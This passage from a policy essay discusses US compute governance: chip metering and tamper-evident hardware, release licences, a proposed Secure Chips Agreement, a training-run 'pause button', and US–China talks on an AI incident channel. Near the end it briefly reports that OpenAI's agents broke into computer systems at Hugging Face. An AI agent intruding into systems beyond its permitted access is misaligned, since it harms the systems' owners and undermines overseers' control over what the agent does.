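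Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such metering, and another four years to get it into enough chips. If they had started in December 2026, it would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, China may make enough of its own chips to avoid the metering.

The security need not be perfect, because a government laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive. Ansari therefore suggests hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. A harder problem is that developers might train a model across many small sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, though frontier models are far larger.

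Political support for chips that can switch themselves off is weak. CSIS reports that the 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Foreign buyers would also dislike them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 could be tracked or disabled remotely, which Nvidia denied. The 2018 Act also gives BIS no power over chips that stay in the United States, where a limit would do most to restrain American developers.

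### Release licences and a safety law

The June 2026 order showed that the government can stop a model release within hours. BIS could make that power fairer by publishing a standard for dangerous models and a deadline for its decisions. But the legal dispute over remote use would remain, and a developer able to identify foreigners could still sell the model to Americans.

A safety law could cover American users and a company's internal use of its models. Most of the federal bills include audits or incident reports, and some leading developers support them. Incident reporting seems easier to pass than audits, because a company can report an accident without delaying a product, while regulators still have to find enough qualified auditors. Either requirement needs Republican votes in Congress and probably Trump's signature.

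### A chips agreement and a pause button

Belfield would use access to chips to spread safety rules around the world. He models his Secure Chips Agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not accept international safeguards. It would develop in four phases:

1. Participating countries would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers. Belfield thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start.
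2. Each holder would be responsible for its chips, and inspectors would carry out random audits.
3. Chips would have to include security features, such as location checks.
4. Countries could import large quantities only if an international AI agency found that they regulated frontier developers properly.

The same condition would apply at home. Governments could require risk assessments before large training runs and deny large numbers of chips to developers that did not cooperate. Belfield proposes that regulators eventually decide whether a company can release a high-risk model.

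He acknowledges the plan could encourage smuggling, anger excluded countries and add to tension with China. But he argues it would offer China more than the existing controls do, because China could earn access to chips by accepting verified safety rules. This is a reasonable answer, although Chinese officials might doubt that Washington would keep its promise.

The United States had no federal frontier safety rule in December 2026, so it might not have met the condition the plan would impose on others. Belfield expected bipartisan support to keep the chip controls in place and did not foresee that a president would trade away part of them.

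*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button", a system for preventing any training run above an agreed size. It would combine limits built into chips, records of who holds the chips, and legal controls on their production and export. A chip might stop after a fixed number of operations or need regular permission to continue. An expert panel would lower the size threshold as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power.

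Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 operations as a possible initial ceiling. Belfield puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at twice that, so a strict ban at this level would cover models far weaker than those on sale in 2026. They do not claim that the technology or the political will already exists. Their plan is useful mainly as a list of what governments would need to build before they could enforce a pause.

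### Would chip controls lead to safety rules?

Supporters of these plans hope that chip controls will create agencies, measures and tools that governments can later use for safety. There is some evidence for this. BIS also drafted the 2024 reporting rule for large training runs, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department, BIS's parent, suspend dangerous models. A chip registry built to catch smugglers could help inspectors find an undeclared training site.

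Measures have also moved from safety policy into export controls. The threshold of 10^26 operations appeared in Biden's safety order before BIS used it to control exports of model weights. Chip controls are therefore not a necessary first step towards safety rules.

Ball doubts that tools designed to restrain a rival will work at home. Export controls deny computing power to adversaries, and he argues that denying it to the American economy would be "senseless". He also warns that a chip that checks what its owner is computing would contain a government-mandated security weakness. Hackers linked to China have already exploited the wiretap systems that American law requires telephone companies to have.

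His warning is a reason to oppose chips that inspect their users' work, but a much weaker reason to oppose location checks or reports on large training runs. The government collected such reports under Biden's order without denying anyone chips. Belfield's domestic plan would deny chips only to companies that broke the safety rules, which is how licensing works in many other industries.

Ball also observes that BIS has lacked money and modern computer systems even though both parties support its work. A new safety regulator could have the same problems. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids them by making the largest developers hire licensed private organisations, an idea close to Ball's proposal.

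The political objection is that rivalry with China mostly builds support for rules that restrain others. It is harder to answer because better chip controls would not change this. They could make a safety rule cheaper to enforce once Congress wants one, but Congress would probably need another reason to want it, such as a serious accident.

### What the US–China dialogue would need

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what information the two sides would share.

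Chip controls had already damaged earlier US-China talks on AI. American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation quickly turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Still, the controls did not make agreement impossible. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

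Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement came three days after the new chip rule was announced, and Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

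Washington could offer to relax chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, but the AI OVERWATCH Act might bar it from doing so for the best chips. The offer would also have to be something Beijing wants, and Beijing has discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200. A promise to add no further controls might be worth more to Beijing. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, said China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". But such a promise would prevent BIS from closing new gaps, and Congress could break it.

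Chip tracking could also help verify a future limit on large training runs, but it would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and China would presumably demand equal access to information about American data centres. An early agreement would therefore have to rely on inspections and electricity monitoring, which already work. The pledge on military decisions is even harder to verify, because chip location records can't show that a human approved an attack.

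The incident channel needs no concessions on chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July.

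The United States had no general federal duty of this kind. Congress could create one, or Trump could try to require reports under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did for training runs, though a later president could revoke that requirement. Managing the rivalry with China would be a reason to place a binding duty on American developers, which it usually is not.
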